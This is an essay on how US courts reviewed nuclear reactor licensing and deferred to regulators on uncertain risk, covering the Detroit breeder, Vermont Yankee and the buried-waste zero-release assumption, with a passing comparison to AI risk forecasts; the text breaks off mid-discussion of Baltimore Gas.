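# How courts defer to nuclear regulators on uncertain scientific risk, and what that implies for AI

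## How American courts review expert agencies and how reactors are licensed

Courts defer to a nuclear regulator when they accept its reasonable judgment even if the judges would have decided otherwise. This practice developed in the United States after Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954. Unions, environmental groups and state governments then began to challenge reactor licences. German and Japanese courts have since had to decide how far to defer to regulators under their own laws.

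A reactor licence rests on a prediction that a plant nobody has yet run will not release dangerous amounts of radiation. Engineers calculate this from small experiments and from experience with other designs. Nobody can test the prediction before the plant operates, and even a decade of safe running reveals little about an accident expected once in a hundred thousand years. When an opponent sues, judges trained as lawyers have to review the prediction. Bazelon (1977), in *Coping with Technology Through the Legal Process*, called judges for the most part "technically illiterate" and counted himself among them. He was then chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where about two-thirds of the caseload concerned federal agencies. Judges who defer too easily leave the agency to check itself, but without enough deference they may overrule physicists on physics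 they have misunderstood. Forecasts about the dangers of advanced AI raise a similar difficulty, since officials may have to act on them before anyone can test them.

### From application to courtroom

A 1946 statute made reactors and their fuel a government monopoly, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), an official history of early nuclear regulation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing them. The AEC also built nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power. Congress did not separate licensing from these other roles until a 1974 Act moved it to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

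The 1954 Act set up a two-step process in which a company obtains a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for a licence to operate it. Before granting the operating licence, the commission must find that the plant will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but Congress did not define "adequate".

The U.S. Supreme Court described how reactors were then licensed in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978). A company filed a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and some information about competition in the power market. The agency's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts required by statute to advise the commission on hazards. A three-member licensing board then held a public hearing. It granted a construction permit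 if it found reasonable assurance that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk, and if the balance of environmental costs and benefits favoured the plant. A losing party could go to an appeal board, then to the commission if the commissioners chose to hear the case, and then to a federal court of appeals. The company went through the same process again for its operating licence, except that the board held a hearing only if somebody contested the application. Since 1989 the NRC's rules have also allowed a combined licence for construction and operation, and the NRC abolished the appeal board in 1991.

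The Hobbs Act sends challenges to licensing orders directly to the courts of appeals, without a trial. Three judges read the record that the agency compiled and hear arguments from lawyers, but no witnesses testify.

### What the judges may examine

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the ground rules and divides most agency work into rulemaking and adjudication. Rulemaking produces a general rule, such as a standard that every reactor must meet. Adjudication decides one case, such as one reactor's licence, after a hearing. To make an ordinary rule, an agency need only publish its proposal, consider written comments from interested people, and issue a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. A formal adjudication is more like a trial, with witnesses and cross-examination.

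The APA also lists the grounds on which a court may overturn an agency's decision. The best known is that the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. Judges applying this test ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts it found to the choice it made. Lawyers use the term "hard look" for either the agency's own serious examination of a problem or the court's close check that the agency made one. After a formal hearing, the agency's findings must also rest on substantial evidence, which is evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough to support them.

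It helps to separate four things that a challenger may ask a court to examine, because judges have treated them very differently.

| Object of review | What the judges ask | Room they usually leave the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Did the agency take every step the law requires? | Little over required steps, much over optional ones |
| Statutory meaning | What does the statute oblige the agency to find or do? | Variable; from 1984 to 2024 courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute (*Chevron* deference) |
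| Facts and predictions | Does the record support what the agency found or forecast? | A great deal, above all on technical matters |
| Policy choice | Given the facts, was the balance of risk, cost and benefit a rational one? | A great deal, within the statute's limits |

When a licensing board finds "reasonable assurance" of no "undue risk", it predicts how likely a reactor core is to melt and also makes a policy choice about how much risk is acceptable. In *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983), Yellin traced this mixing of prediction and policy to the political compromise behind the APA. The reformers of the 1930s wanted experts to settle facts and judges to settle law. Yellin argued that this was workable while expertise meant practical knowledge of an industry. Modern agencies rely on mathematical models that a generalist judge cannot readily follow, and their technical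 choices involve ethical ones.

### The breeder reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from Toledo. Fast neutrons escaping from the core would turn a surrounding blanket of uranium into plutonium, so the reactor would make about 1.2 units of fuel for each unit it used.

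Experience with breeder reactors was limited and not encouraging. On 29 November 1955 the government's small experimental breeder partly melted its core in a two-second incident. Later analysis suggested that fuel rods had bowed in the heat and sped up the chain reaction. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the advisory committee wrote to the AEC's general manager on 6 June 1956 that it knew of no facts showing the Detroit reactor to be unsafe, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at that site without hazard to the public. Committee members wanted more experiments but disagreed about how much these would help. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, put his confidence at about 95% and that of some colleagues as low as 50%.

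Brooks also wrote that new technologies produce surprises their designers do not anticipate, many of them in "matters of apparently trivial detail". He drew a clear line between prediction and policy, since he thought the committee should describe the danger conservatively and leave the AEC to decide "what probability of an accident they are willing to accept".

The AEC regarded the letter as confidential, although a senior official had given PRDC a copy. It became public partly because Commissioner Thomas Murray read its conclusions to a congressional subcommittee. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a provisional construction permit, with Murray voting against. Their staff agreed that the safety information was insufficient but expected research to fill the gap before the reactor ran. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit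 on that basis, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Three unions with members in the area demanded a hearing, and in 1959, after long proceedings, the AEC confirmed the permit. The unions challenged it in the D.C. Circuit and won two to one in 1960, with Bazelon in the majority. The court thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that PRDC would get its operating licence if the permit stood, and therefore held that the AEC had to make the full safety finding before construction began. The majority also wanted "compelling reasons" for putting a reactor so close to a large population. Judge Warren Burger dissented, objecting that his colleagues were taking over a responsibility Congress had given the AEC.

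The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) reversed that ruling by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan read the AEC's regulation as requiring two findings of different strength. For a permit, the AEC needed enough information for reasonable assurance about a reactor of the "general type"; it needed a definitive finding about the final design only for the operating licence. Brennan gave several reasons for respecting the AEC's reading. Reactor technology was changing fast, and a problem that looked insoluble might be solved during construction. The officials who had put the new scheme into operation deserved some trust about how it worked. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC had heard about the practice repeatedly and had never proposed to change it. Brennan also found no requirement for "compelling reasons" in the statute.

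The justices were deciding what the statute meant, not whether the reactor was safe enough, because the unions did not dispute that substantial evidence supported the AEC's finding. Brennan noted that the reactor building could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought at all likely. In March 1956 a PRDC physicist had put one hypothetical accident at five tons. The subcommittee that heard him drew no firm conclusion, PRDC filed a further report on containment that July, and the AEC's staff decided that the building would hold the worst credible accident. Brennan did not need to ask how the experts had got from the earlier figure to the later one. Archibald Cox, who argued the case for the government, wrote to a senator that the Act gave courts "no power to second-guess the Commission" and that a bad enough mistake could end in tragedy. He still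 thought the AEC less likely than a court to make one.

Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, attacked the timing. The AEC had conceded that it had "not been positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant release. Once a company had spent millions, Douglas wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He called the AEC's approach "light-hearted". Brennan answered that PRDC was building at its own risk, that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, and that the Court could not assume the AEC would exceed its powers.

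PRDC got its licence. According to *Fermi*, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page on the site, a zirconium plate at the bottom of the vessel came loose in October 1966 as operators were raising the power, and it blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Two fuel assemblies began to melt. Radiation alarms sounded, the operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release followed. Repairs and investigation took three years and nine months, and in 1972 the company decided to close the plant for good. Nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted, according to *Meltdown Proof* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record. The loose zirconium had been a precaution. According to the group's *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, designers had lined the structures under the core with it to protect them from molten fuel if the core ever melted.

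In 1956 Brooks had forecast this sort of accident, one caused by a surprise in a trivial detail. It is harder to tell whether Douglas was right. The licence came after the money was spent, but that does not prove that the spending led to the licence. The plate came loose during the gradual increase in power that Brennan had listed among the safeguards for the public.

### Calvert Cliffs: a duty to consider the environment

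*Power Reactor* concerned radiation. The AEC had long said it had no authority over other kinds of damage, such as the effect of a plant's hot water on a river or bay. It could no longer take that position under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force from 1 January 1970. NEPA requires every federal agency to study and disclose the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The agency must write a "detailed statement", now called an environmental impact statement, that covers the effects, which harms could be avoided, and the alternatives, but NEPA does not dictate what the agency then decides.

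The AEC took eleven months to adopt rules for applying NEPA, and opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged four of them. Licensing boards could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. They could not hear any non-radiological issue in a case announced before 4 March 1971. If another agency had certified that a plant met its standards, for instance on water quality, the AEC would accept that finding without its own review. For plants already under construction, the AEC would not consider changing the design until it reviewed the operating licence.

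In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected all four. NEPA requires the statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review, and the AEC had taken this to mean that the statement should travel with the file. Wright called that a "crabbed interpretation" which made "a mockery of the Act". He wrote that an orderly transition still had to move "at a pace faster than a funeral procession". Another agency's certificate showed only that pollution stayed below a limit. The AEC still had to weigh the remaining damage against the benefits of that particular plant, because no other agency was in a position to do so. The ruling on half-built plants addressed the worry that Douglas had raised ten years earlier, because an agency that waits until a plant is finished will find every alteration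 expensive.

Wright was strict about procedure and the meaning of NEPA but lenient about the outcome. He thought courts probably could not reverse the AEC's final balance unless it was arbitrary or clearly gave too little weight to the environment. Brennan had respected the AEC's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, but Wright showed no such respect for its reading of NEPA. One plausible reason is that the AEC administered the Atomic Energy Act, whereas NEPA binds every agency and the AEC had no special knowledge of it.

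Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) reported that the ruling required the agency to assess a broad range of conventional environmental effects for each plant awaiting a permit or licence. A comment in a legal journal, *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), interpreted the ruling as notice to all other federal agencies.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

*Calvert Cliffs* left open what judges should do when an agency has followed the required steps and the dispute is about its science. Two D.C. Circuit judges gave opposing answers in cases about cars and petrol. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), manufacturers wanted an extra year to meet emission limits. Judge Harold Leventhal, writing for the court, examined the statistical method the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used to predict that they could comply in time, and sent the decision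 back because the agency had not shown the method to be reliable. Bazelon agreed that the decision should go back, but he wrote that he did not know enough to say whether the statistics were valid, and he would have sent it back for a better hearing.

The argument peaked in a case about lead in petrol. The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in stages, based on suggestive but incomplete evidence of harm. A three-judge panel struck down the rules. As the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records, the full court then set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case. In 1976 it upheld the rules by five votes to four. Wright's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corp v Environmental Protection Agency* begins with the observation that people have become better at altering their environment than at foreseeing the results. It allowed the EPA to act on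 a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Bazelon and Leventhal both joined it and each wrote a separate opinion. The D.C. Circuit lists Judge Carl McGowan as joining Bazelon's.

Bazelon thought lay judges would make dangerous mistakes if they tried to check the mathematics. He wanted them to require procedures that force an agency to set out its evidence and reasoning, so that other scientists and the public can find any errors. Leventhal replied that Congress can give agencies such broad powers only because courts make sure the agencies use them rationally. He argued that a judge cannot honestly certify a technical argument as reasonable without understanding it, and that doing so is worse than no review at all. In his view, judges must therefore learn enough of the science to follow the agency's reasoning, and then leave the decision to the agency.

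Under Bazelon's approach, an agency can hold an excellent hearing and still reason badly. Under Leventhal's, a judge who has studied a subject for a few weeks can mistake his own confusion for the agency's, or accept a bad model because it looks rigorous. Neither approach would probably have found the loose zirconium plate in the Detroit reactor. But Bazelon's would have made the advisory committee's letter public before the AEC voted, and Leventhal's would have made the AEC explain how "insufficient information" in June became an adequate basis for a permit in August.

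In *Vermont Yankee*, two years after *Ethyl*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges generally may not impose procedures beyond those in the APA, which ended Bazelon's programme. Leventhal's fared better. According to a lecture that the D.C. Bar published, he was the principal author of the requirements that an agency disclose the data behind a rule and answer every significant comment on it, and by 1978 those requirements had already firmly established the courts' involvement in the agencies' work.

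## Vermont Yankee (1978): may a court demand better procedure?

The licensing board opened its hearing on the Vermont Yankee reactor, at Vernon on the Connecticut River, on 10 August 1971. *Calvert Cliffs*, decided less than three weeks earlier, required the AEC to weigh the plant's environmental effects before granting an operating licence. Two groups, the recently founded Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, argued that those effects included what happened to the spent fuel. The plant's environmental impact statement covered that subject in two sentences. Judges later heard that the plant would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year for 40 years. Plutonium stays dangerous for about 250,000 years.

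The board refused to consider it, and in June 1972 the appeal board agreed. Over 40 years the fuel might go to any of several reprocessing plants, which separate reusable plutonium and uranium from the rest, and some of those plants did not exist yet. The appeal board thought the effects too "contingent and presently indefinable" to evaluate. It preferred to wait until somebody applied for a licence to reprocess or bury the waste, although the reactors would already have produced the waste by then.

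### Two days in February 1973

The same argument kept coming up in other licensing cases, so in November 1972 the AEC proposed to settle it for all reactors by rulemaking. Licensing boards could either go on ignoring reprocessing and disposal or add a fixed set of numbers, listed in Table S-3, to each reactor's cost-benefit analysis. For the table, the staff calculated the land, water and fossil fuel used, and the pollution released, at each stage from the mine onwards in supplying a model reactor with a year's fuel and dealing with the waste. Liquid releases of uranium and its decay products, for example, came to 2.4 curies, of which 2 came from milling the ore. For waste storage and burial, the table listed only the land a repository would occupy.

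The APA required no hearing, but the AEC held one on 1 and 2 February 1973 before two scientists and a lawyer, who could question the speakers. The AEC did not let participants cross-examine anyone or demand internal documents. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger 2005) suggests that it refused because hearings in a recent rulemaking on emergency cooling systems, where it had allowed cross-examination, had lasted more than 100 days. The opponents concluded from the same hearings that only cross-examination and access to documents would bring out doubts among junior staff that senior officials left out of their testimony.

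Almost everything the AEC said about highly radioactive waste came from Frank Pittman, who ran the division responsible for managing it. His 20-page statement gave the public its first description of the planned facilities. The AEC would seal the waste in canisters and keep them in pools of water at the surface for up to 100 years, until a permanent repository was ready. Pittman acknowledged that the waste would melt if the cooling failed for long enough. But he said the water would take at least 16 hours to start boiling, operators would have about a week to intervene before it boiled away, and the waste would take another day to begin melting. He judged such an accident "incredible". He also said there was a "very high" chance of showing within 10 to 15 years that salt beds were a safe place for permanent burial, and he called public worry about waste a "bugaboo".

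Pittman cited no studies and did not mention that the AEC had already chosen a salt bed at Lyons, Kansas, and had to abandon it. Old oil and gas wells ran through the area, and a neighbouring mine had lost some 175,000 gallons of water underground. In its revised survey, the staff attributed the delay to "subsequent events". One member of the hearing board complained that the staff had not documented its assumptions. The staff answered with 56 pages, but fewer than two concerned Pittman's subject, and those corrected four small errors.

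In April 1974 the AEC adopted the table. The agency called the effects of the whole fuel cycle "relatively insignificant", so it did not apply the new rule to plants whose environmental statements were already finished, and Vermont Yankee kept its licence.

### Bazelon and Tamm

NRDC challenged both the rule and the licence, and in July 1976 the D.C. Circuit ruled for it on both in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Bazelon, writing for himself and a visiting judge, first held that NEPA required the agency to consider waste properly before it licensed a reactor, either plant by plant or in a general rule.

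He then reviewed the evidence for the rule. He found the staff's survey of mining, milling and most other stages adequate, "even admirable". He described Pittman's account of waste as "vague, but glowing". Bazelon objected that nobody could tell whether Pittman was right, because Pittman had given other experts nothing to check, and the AEC had brushed aside the criticisms that opponents still managed to make. Where a prediction lies "on the frontiers of science and technology", he wrote, the agency has to explore how deep the uncertainty goes. Seven years later, in *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court used much the same image to argue for more deference.

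Some evidence suggested that more probing would have helped. In March 1975 a four-man task force that included Pittman reported "many technical problems and uncertainties" in handling spent fuel and its waste, and costs "very much higher" than the government had assumed. According to Metzger, the first version of Bazelon's opinion wrongly stated that the hearing board had not questioned Pittman at all. The board had asked him about the surface store, though not about the permanent repository. When the NRC pointed this out, the court deleted the statement and changed nothing else.

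Bazelon was much less clear about what he wanted the NRC to do in response. He listed possible remedies, including informal meetings between staff and opponents, access to documents, outside advisory committees, limited cross-examination and money for opponents' research. He said he was not ordering any of them, that perhaps none would be enough, and that the original procedures might work if the agency applied them in a more "sensitive, deliberate manner".

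Judge Edward Tamm agreed that the record was too thin and that the rule had to go back to the agency. But he thought the procedure had been fine, since the AEC had given the opponents more than the APA required. The record lacked Pittman's supporting material, and Tamm would have asked only for that. In his view, the court should defer if the NRC could show how Pittman and the staff had reached their conclusions, and strike the rule down if it could not. He compared his colleagues' instructions to a multiple-choice test whose answers include "all of the above" and "none of the above". He also predicted that the agency would add some unfavourable studies to the file, outweigh them with favourable ones and adopt the same rule again.

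Bazelon replied that this was no reason to excuse the agency from the exercise, because officials are less likely to persist in an error once it is public. His better answer, in a footnote, was that Tamm's remedy would let Pittman add new evidence without comment from anyone outside the agency, which Bazelon thought the APA itself forbade.

### Rehnquist's three reasons

The NRC stopped licensing reactors for several months while it revised its survey and drafted an interim rule. The NRC and the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, disagreed about what the lower court had decided, and presented both views to the Supreme Court in a single brief. The NRC argued that the lower court had condemned its procedures, and asked for review. The Solicitor General opposed review, arguing that the lower court had only found the evidence inadequate.

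On 3 April 1978, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC*, all seven participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse. Justice William Rehnquist conceded that Bazelon's meaning was "not entirely free from doubt", but he read the opinion as a ruling on procedure and rejected it because the APA generally sets the most procedure that courts may require of an agency making a rule. Agencies may choose to do more, and Congress may order more.

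NRDC had cited a 1945 Senate report that said important matters should receive more elaborate public procedures. Rehnquist answered that the report left agencies to decide when to use them. He allowed for exceptions in "extremely rare" cases, such as when a rule singles out a few people and so raises a constitutional question, or perhaps when an agency breaks with long-settled practice without explanation. He found nothing in NEPA that required procedures beyond those in the APA. He also gave three practical reasons why courts should not demand more.

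One of Rehnquist's reasons was predictability. If judges ask after the event whether an agency used the best procedure, no agency can know in advance what will satisfy them, and a cautious one will hold a full trial every time. Tamm had already shown how little guidance the NRC could take from Bazelon's list, and the cooling-system hearings showed how burdensome a full trial might be. The claim that cautious agencies would always hold full trials is weaker. Bazelon had cited research by Stephen Williams, then a law professor, who found that most parties who went to court and won the right to cross-examine never used it. They settled for written explanations of the agency's methods or meetings with its staff. The review that Rehnquist left in place is also hard to predict, since an agency cannot be sure beforehand how much evidence a court will want.

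Rehnquist also objected to hindsight, which he called "Monday morning quarterbacking". The D.C. Circuit had judged the AEC's choice of procedure by the resulting transcript, although the AEC had to choose before anyone had spoken. His objection is fair about the AEC's initial choice in November 1972, but less fair about what followed, because the opponents asked for cross-examination at the hearing itself. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, complained there that Pittman had not explained himself. The AEC later objected that the opponents had never specified what questioning Pittman would reveal, which was a lot to expect of people who had only just heard his plans.

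Rehnquist thought perhaps the most important reason was that a rulemaking record differs from a trial record. A trial record consists of the testimony and exhibits. An agency making an ordinary rule need not hold a hearing at all, and it may rely on studies in its files. So a poor hearing does not prove that the agency lacked evidence, and a longer hearing will not necessarily supply any. This is persuasive against the assumption that more procedure means better evidence, but it does little for the AEC in this case, since Pittman had referred to "extensive evaluations" of cooling methods without identifying one of them. It also makes Bazelon's footnote more pressing, because opponents need to see the agency's files if the evidence is there.

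### The Midland reactors

The Court decided a second case in the same opinion. In January 1969, Consumers Power applied to build two reactors at Midland, Michigan, across the river from a Dow Chemical works that would buy their steam. A local group, Saginaw, submitted 119 environmental objections. Seventeen concerned energy conservation, arguing that the plant would be unnecessary if people used less electricity. Saginaw then stayed away from the environmental hearings, which its lawyer blamed on a scheduling conflict with the cooling-system hearings. The AEC granted the permit. It later declined to reopen the question, saying that anyone raising such a new idea had to offer enough to make a reasonable person inquire further.

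In the D.C. Circuit's *Aeschliman v. NRC* (1976), issued on the same day as the waste decision, Bazelon held that the AEC should have looked into energy conservation on its own initiative. He drew on *Calvert Cliffs*, which had held that the AEC could not sit back like an umpire. Rehnquist did not dispute that the agency had to consider every significant environmental effect. But he thought an "alternative" had to be feasible, and that opponents had to take part in a way that made their position clear to the agency. He also judged the AEC by what it knew in 1972, writing that few people in government had seriously considered conservation before the oil shortages of 1973.

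The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) disputed that history. According to the article, AEC witnesses had repeatedly told Congress that the agency had to consider conservation, starting up to two years before the staff wrote the Midland statement. If so, the idea was less novel to the AEC than Rehnquist supposed. Saginaw's failure to argue its case is a better ground for the result than novelty.

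The other dispute was about the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose letter had caused trouble over the Detroit breeder. In its report on Midland, the committee mentioned "other problems" common to large reactors, referred to earlier reports for the details, and said it believed engineers could solve the problems during construction. Bazelon's court held that the licensing board should have sent the report back for an explanation that a layperson could follow. Rehnquist wrote that undoing years of work over such a point "borders on the Kafkaesque". He noted that the earlier reports were on file in the agency's public reading room, that no member of the public had asked for a clearer report, and that the committee's main job was to advise the commission.

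Rehnquist's reading of the statute is convincing, but it lets the committee write reports that the public can't easily understand. In 1956 a senator, a union official or a newspaper reader could understand the words "insufficient information", whereas a Midland resident who wanted to know the committee's concerns had to find the right earlier reports and understand them. Rehnquist also exaggerated the damage done by the appeals court's decision. Judge Charles Fahy, who had sat on the Midland panel, protested in a memorandum to his colleagues, copied to the Chief Justice, that their decision had not stopped construction. Consumers Power abandoned the reactors in 1984, after spending about $4 billion.

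### Who decides whether to have nuclear power

Near the end of the opinion, Rehnquist wrote that nuclear energy might one day be cheap and safe, "or it may not". Congress had decided to try it and had given judges only a limited role in reviewing the attempt. If the decision proved mistaken, Congress or the states would have to make that judgment, and judges should not reopen the question "under the guise of judicial review of agency action".

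Rehnquist's passage is hard to dispute as a statement about who should choose the country's sources of energy, but Bazelon had not claimed that choice for himself. He had pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act promotes nuclear power only so far as is consistent with public health and safety. Congress later passed NEPA, and a court that makes an agency count waste under that statute is carrying out Congress's decision without overturning the earlier one. Rehnquist accepted that waste belonged in the calculation, as the NRC no longer denied it. The passage is best read as a warning about motive. Rehnquist evidently suspected that the D.C. Circuit's judges disliked reactors and were using procedure to slow them down.

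### Critics and defenders

Academics and lower courts were unenthusiastic about the decision. McGinley (1979), in *Vermont Yankee and the Evolution of Administrative Procedure*, called it a "sweeping denunciation" of how the lower courts had treated rulemaking. The debate is easiest to follow in three articles published within months of the decision, by Richard Stewart and Clark Byse, both of Harvard Law School, and by Antonin Scalia, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice.

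Stewart argued that procedure should be allowed to evolve, because the Congress of 1946 had not foreseen that agencies would use a few weeks of written comments to settle large scientific questions for a whole industry. Judges had adapted the old statute to this new work. Byse replied that Congress had left the choice of extra procedures to the agencies, and that judges who thought this unwise had no authority to change it. Scalia agreed with Byse about authority. Beck's *Connecticut Yankee in King Rehnquist's Court* quotes him describing the APA as "a sort of superstatute" that nobody should lightly supplant or embellish. He also thought the D.C. Circuit had been at odds with the Supreme Court's earlier rulings for years. But Metzger notes that Scalia shared Stewart's low opinion of Pittman's testimony, so one could think both that Bazelon had exceeded his powers and that the AEC had not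 made its case.

Byse and Scalia seem to be right about the courts' authority. The APA provides for trial-type hearings in some proceedings and not in others, and a judge who adds them wherever a subject is difficult has rewritten that division. The practical objection to *Vermont Yankee* is harder to answer. As the Environmental Law Reporter observed, judges find it harder to check an agency's reasoning as the science becomes more technical, which is when they most need to know that qualified people have argued it out. After the decision, judges could still review the agency's reasoning, but they could no longer order extra procedures, which required less knowledge of physics. Metzger makes a similar point, and adds that agencies afterwards had less reason to experiment with new kinds of hearing.

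### What the lower courts kept

After *Vermont Yankee*, courts stopped ordering cross-examination but still required more than the bare procedure of 1946. They kept Leventhal's two requirements, that agencies disclose their data and answer significant comments, and attributed them to the words of the APA. Judges reasoned that people cannot comment usefully on data they have not seen, and that a statement of basis and purpose does not explain a rule if it ignores serious objections. The D.C. Circuit had adopted both readings in 1973 in *Portland Cement*, a case about air pollution. In 1977 a New York appeals court used them to reject a federal rule on smoked fish, because officials had not disclosed their scientific sources or answered the claim that the required heating would ruin the product.

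Metzger thinks these readings stretch the text. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, raised a similar objection in 2008, when the D.C. Circuit ordered the Federal Communications Commission to release the hidden parts of staff studies behind a rule on radio interference. He wrote separately that the duty to disclose had no basis in the APA and was hard to square with *Vermont Yankee*, but he followed it as settled precedent. The duty to answer comments is more secure. In the Midland half of his opinion, Rehnquist quoted *Portland Cement* for the rule that a comment must be significant before an agency's failure to answer it matters. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court repeated that agencies must respond to significant comments. In the same decision, it relied on *Vermont Yankee* to strike down a procedural rule that the D.C. Circuit had invented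 about how agencies may change their interpretations.

Bazelon lost on cross-examination, but the position in his footnote has largely prevailed. A witness like Pittman could still avoid questions from his opponents today, but his agency would have to publish the studies he relied on and explain why it rejected the opponents' criticisms. In a technical dispute, these requirements may well be more useful than cross-examination, provided that somebody outside the agency has the time and training to read the studies.

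### The question the Court sent back

The opinion did not uphold Table S-3. Rehnquist ruled only that the D.C. Circuit could not strike it down for want of better procedures. He sent back the question of whether the evidence supported the table, leaving the circuit's judges "entirely free to agree or disagree" with Tamm that it did not. NRDC and its allies presented the result as a virtual victory, which the Environmental Law Reporter thought too optimistic given the opinion's severe tone. Paul Verkuil complained that the Court had left the standard for reviewing the evidence obscure. In *Judicial Review of Informal Rulemaking*, he called the ruling "surprisingly limited in its holding" and said it needed a sequel.

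The NRC had meanwhile applied an interim table to Vermont Yankee and found that the balance still favoured the plant. It had replaced the original table twice by the time the D.C. Circuit decided *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982). Pittman's confidence in burial carried over into the new versions as the zero-release assumption, which held that nothing would escape from a repository once it was sealed. The judges had to decide whether an agency could rationally assume that.

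## Baltimore Gas (1983): assuming that buried waste will never leak

Table S-3, which gives standard figures for one year of a model 1,000-megawatt reactor, went through three main versions between 1974 and 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said the final figures differed only slightly from the interim ones. But over those years the agency became much more open about how little it knew.

| Version | Entry for buried high-level waste | Uncertainty the agency acknowledged | What boards could discuss beyond the table |
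|---|---|---|---|
| April 1974 (original) | None | Very little; the staff expected new technology to isolate the waste | Nothing, as boards first understood the rule |
| March 1977 (interim) | 11 million curies, "Buried at Federal Repository" | The repository's stability, human intrusion and future ways of life; research would settle most of this in a few years | Health effects, after an amendment in April 1978 |
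| July 1979 (final) | The same | Whether a suitable site would turn up and how well it would perform | Health, social, economic and cumulative effects |

A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium. Under all three versions, boards had to apply the zero-release assumption to this waste. The D.C. Circuit recounts that the NRC's appeal board worried about the 1977 entry because the commissioners openly called the assumption uncertain. The appeal board strongly implied that a different reading could change the result in some cases, but concluded that the commissioners wanted boards to assume zero.

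### An imaginary salt mine

No repository existed, so the NRC's staff analysed a hypothetical one, several hundred metres down in a bed of rock salt. Salt dissolves easily, so a bed that has lasted for millions of years has probably stayed dry. Salt also flows slowly under pressure, which tends to close cracks. The main danger was that water would get in, dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. A geological fault, a meteorite, or people digging or drilling there, by accident or on purpose, might let water in. The commissioners thought all of this improbable. They were less sure that anyone would find a suitable salt bed, and called the evidence for it "tentative but favorable".

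The odds came from a study that the NRC ordered after its defeat in the D.C. Circuit in 1976. Bishop and Miraglia (1976) reported in *Environmental Survey of the Reprocessing and Waste Management Portions* that only a meteorite two kilometres wide could break open a repository 600 metres down. One that size would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years. A fault would cut through a repository in the Delaware Basin of New Mexico once in 25 billion years, and a 50-megaton bomb exploded at the surface would not reach the waste. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), when the government's lawyer, David Strauss, cited similar odds for a meteorite, a justice asked whether anyone had a record of the most recent one.

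By one estimate in the study, however, people drilling at random for oil or minerals would break into the repository about once every 2,500 years. Bishop and Miraglia called this a first-order estimate that might be lower if access were controlled and higher if people searched for resources at the site. They added that the researchers behind it had not worked out the consequences. At that rate, people would drill about 100 holes into the repository over the 250,000 years for which the waste stays dangerous. Each would probably bring up very little waste, but the total is hard to describe as zero.

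The staff also considered models of groundwater carrying waste away from a failed repository. The modeled doses were about as large as natural background radiation, but the staff warned that estimating the actual risk would require data from a real site.

### A risk that could never affect a licence

In April 1982 the D.C. Circuit struck down all three versions of the table, in another opinion by Bazelon. If the NRC meant the zero as a statement of fact, he thought it plainly wrong. He reasoned that an agency may leave an effect out of an environmental statement when there is no significant risk of it, but not merely because the agency thinks it unlikely. Otherwise, any agency could escape NEPA by predicting that its project would go well. Government geologists had testified about the uncertainties, and a federal review group had reported that zero release "cannot be assured". The commissioners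 themselves agreed that they could not be certain of finding a site or of how it would perform.

Bazelon suspected, though, that the NRC meant the zero as an instruction to boards to get on with licensing because the commissioners had already considered the risk. He accepted that in principle the commissioners could set one value for every plant, or decide that some benefit common to all reactors outweighed the risk and tell boards to ignore both. He also approved the table's figures for radioactive gases, to the extent that the staff had assumed the worst. But the commissioners had not called the risk from buried waste insignificant or weighed it against any benefit. They had considered it "alone, in a vacuum" and then left it out of the licensing calculation. A plant whose benefits barely exceeded its costs would therefore get the same licensing decision whether the chance of a leak was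 one in a million or one in three.

According to Bazelon, the assumption of zero releases left out the risk that the repository would leak and the risk that there would never be one, in which case the waste would sit somewhere else, possibly at the plant that made it.

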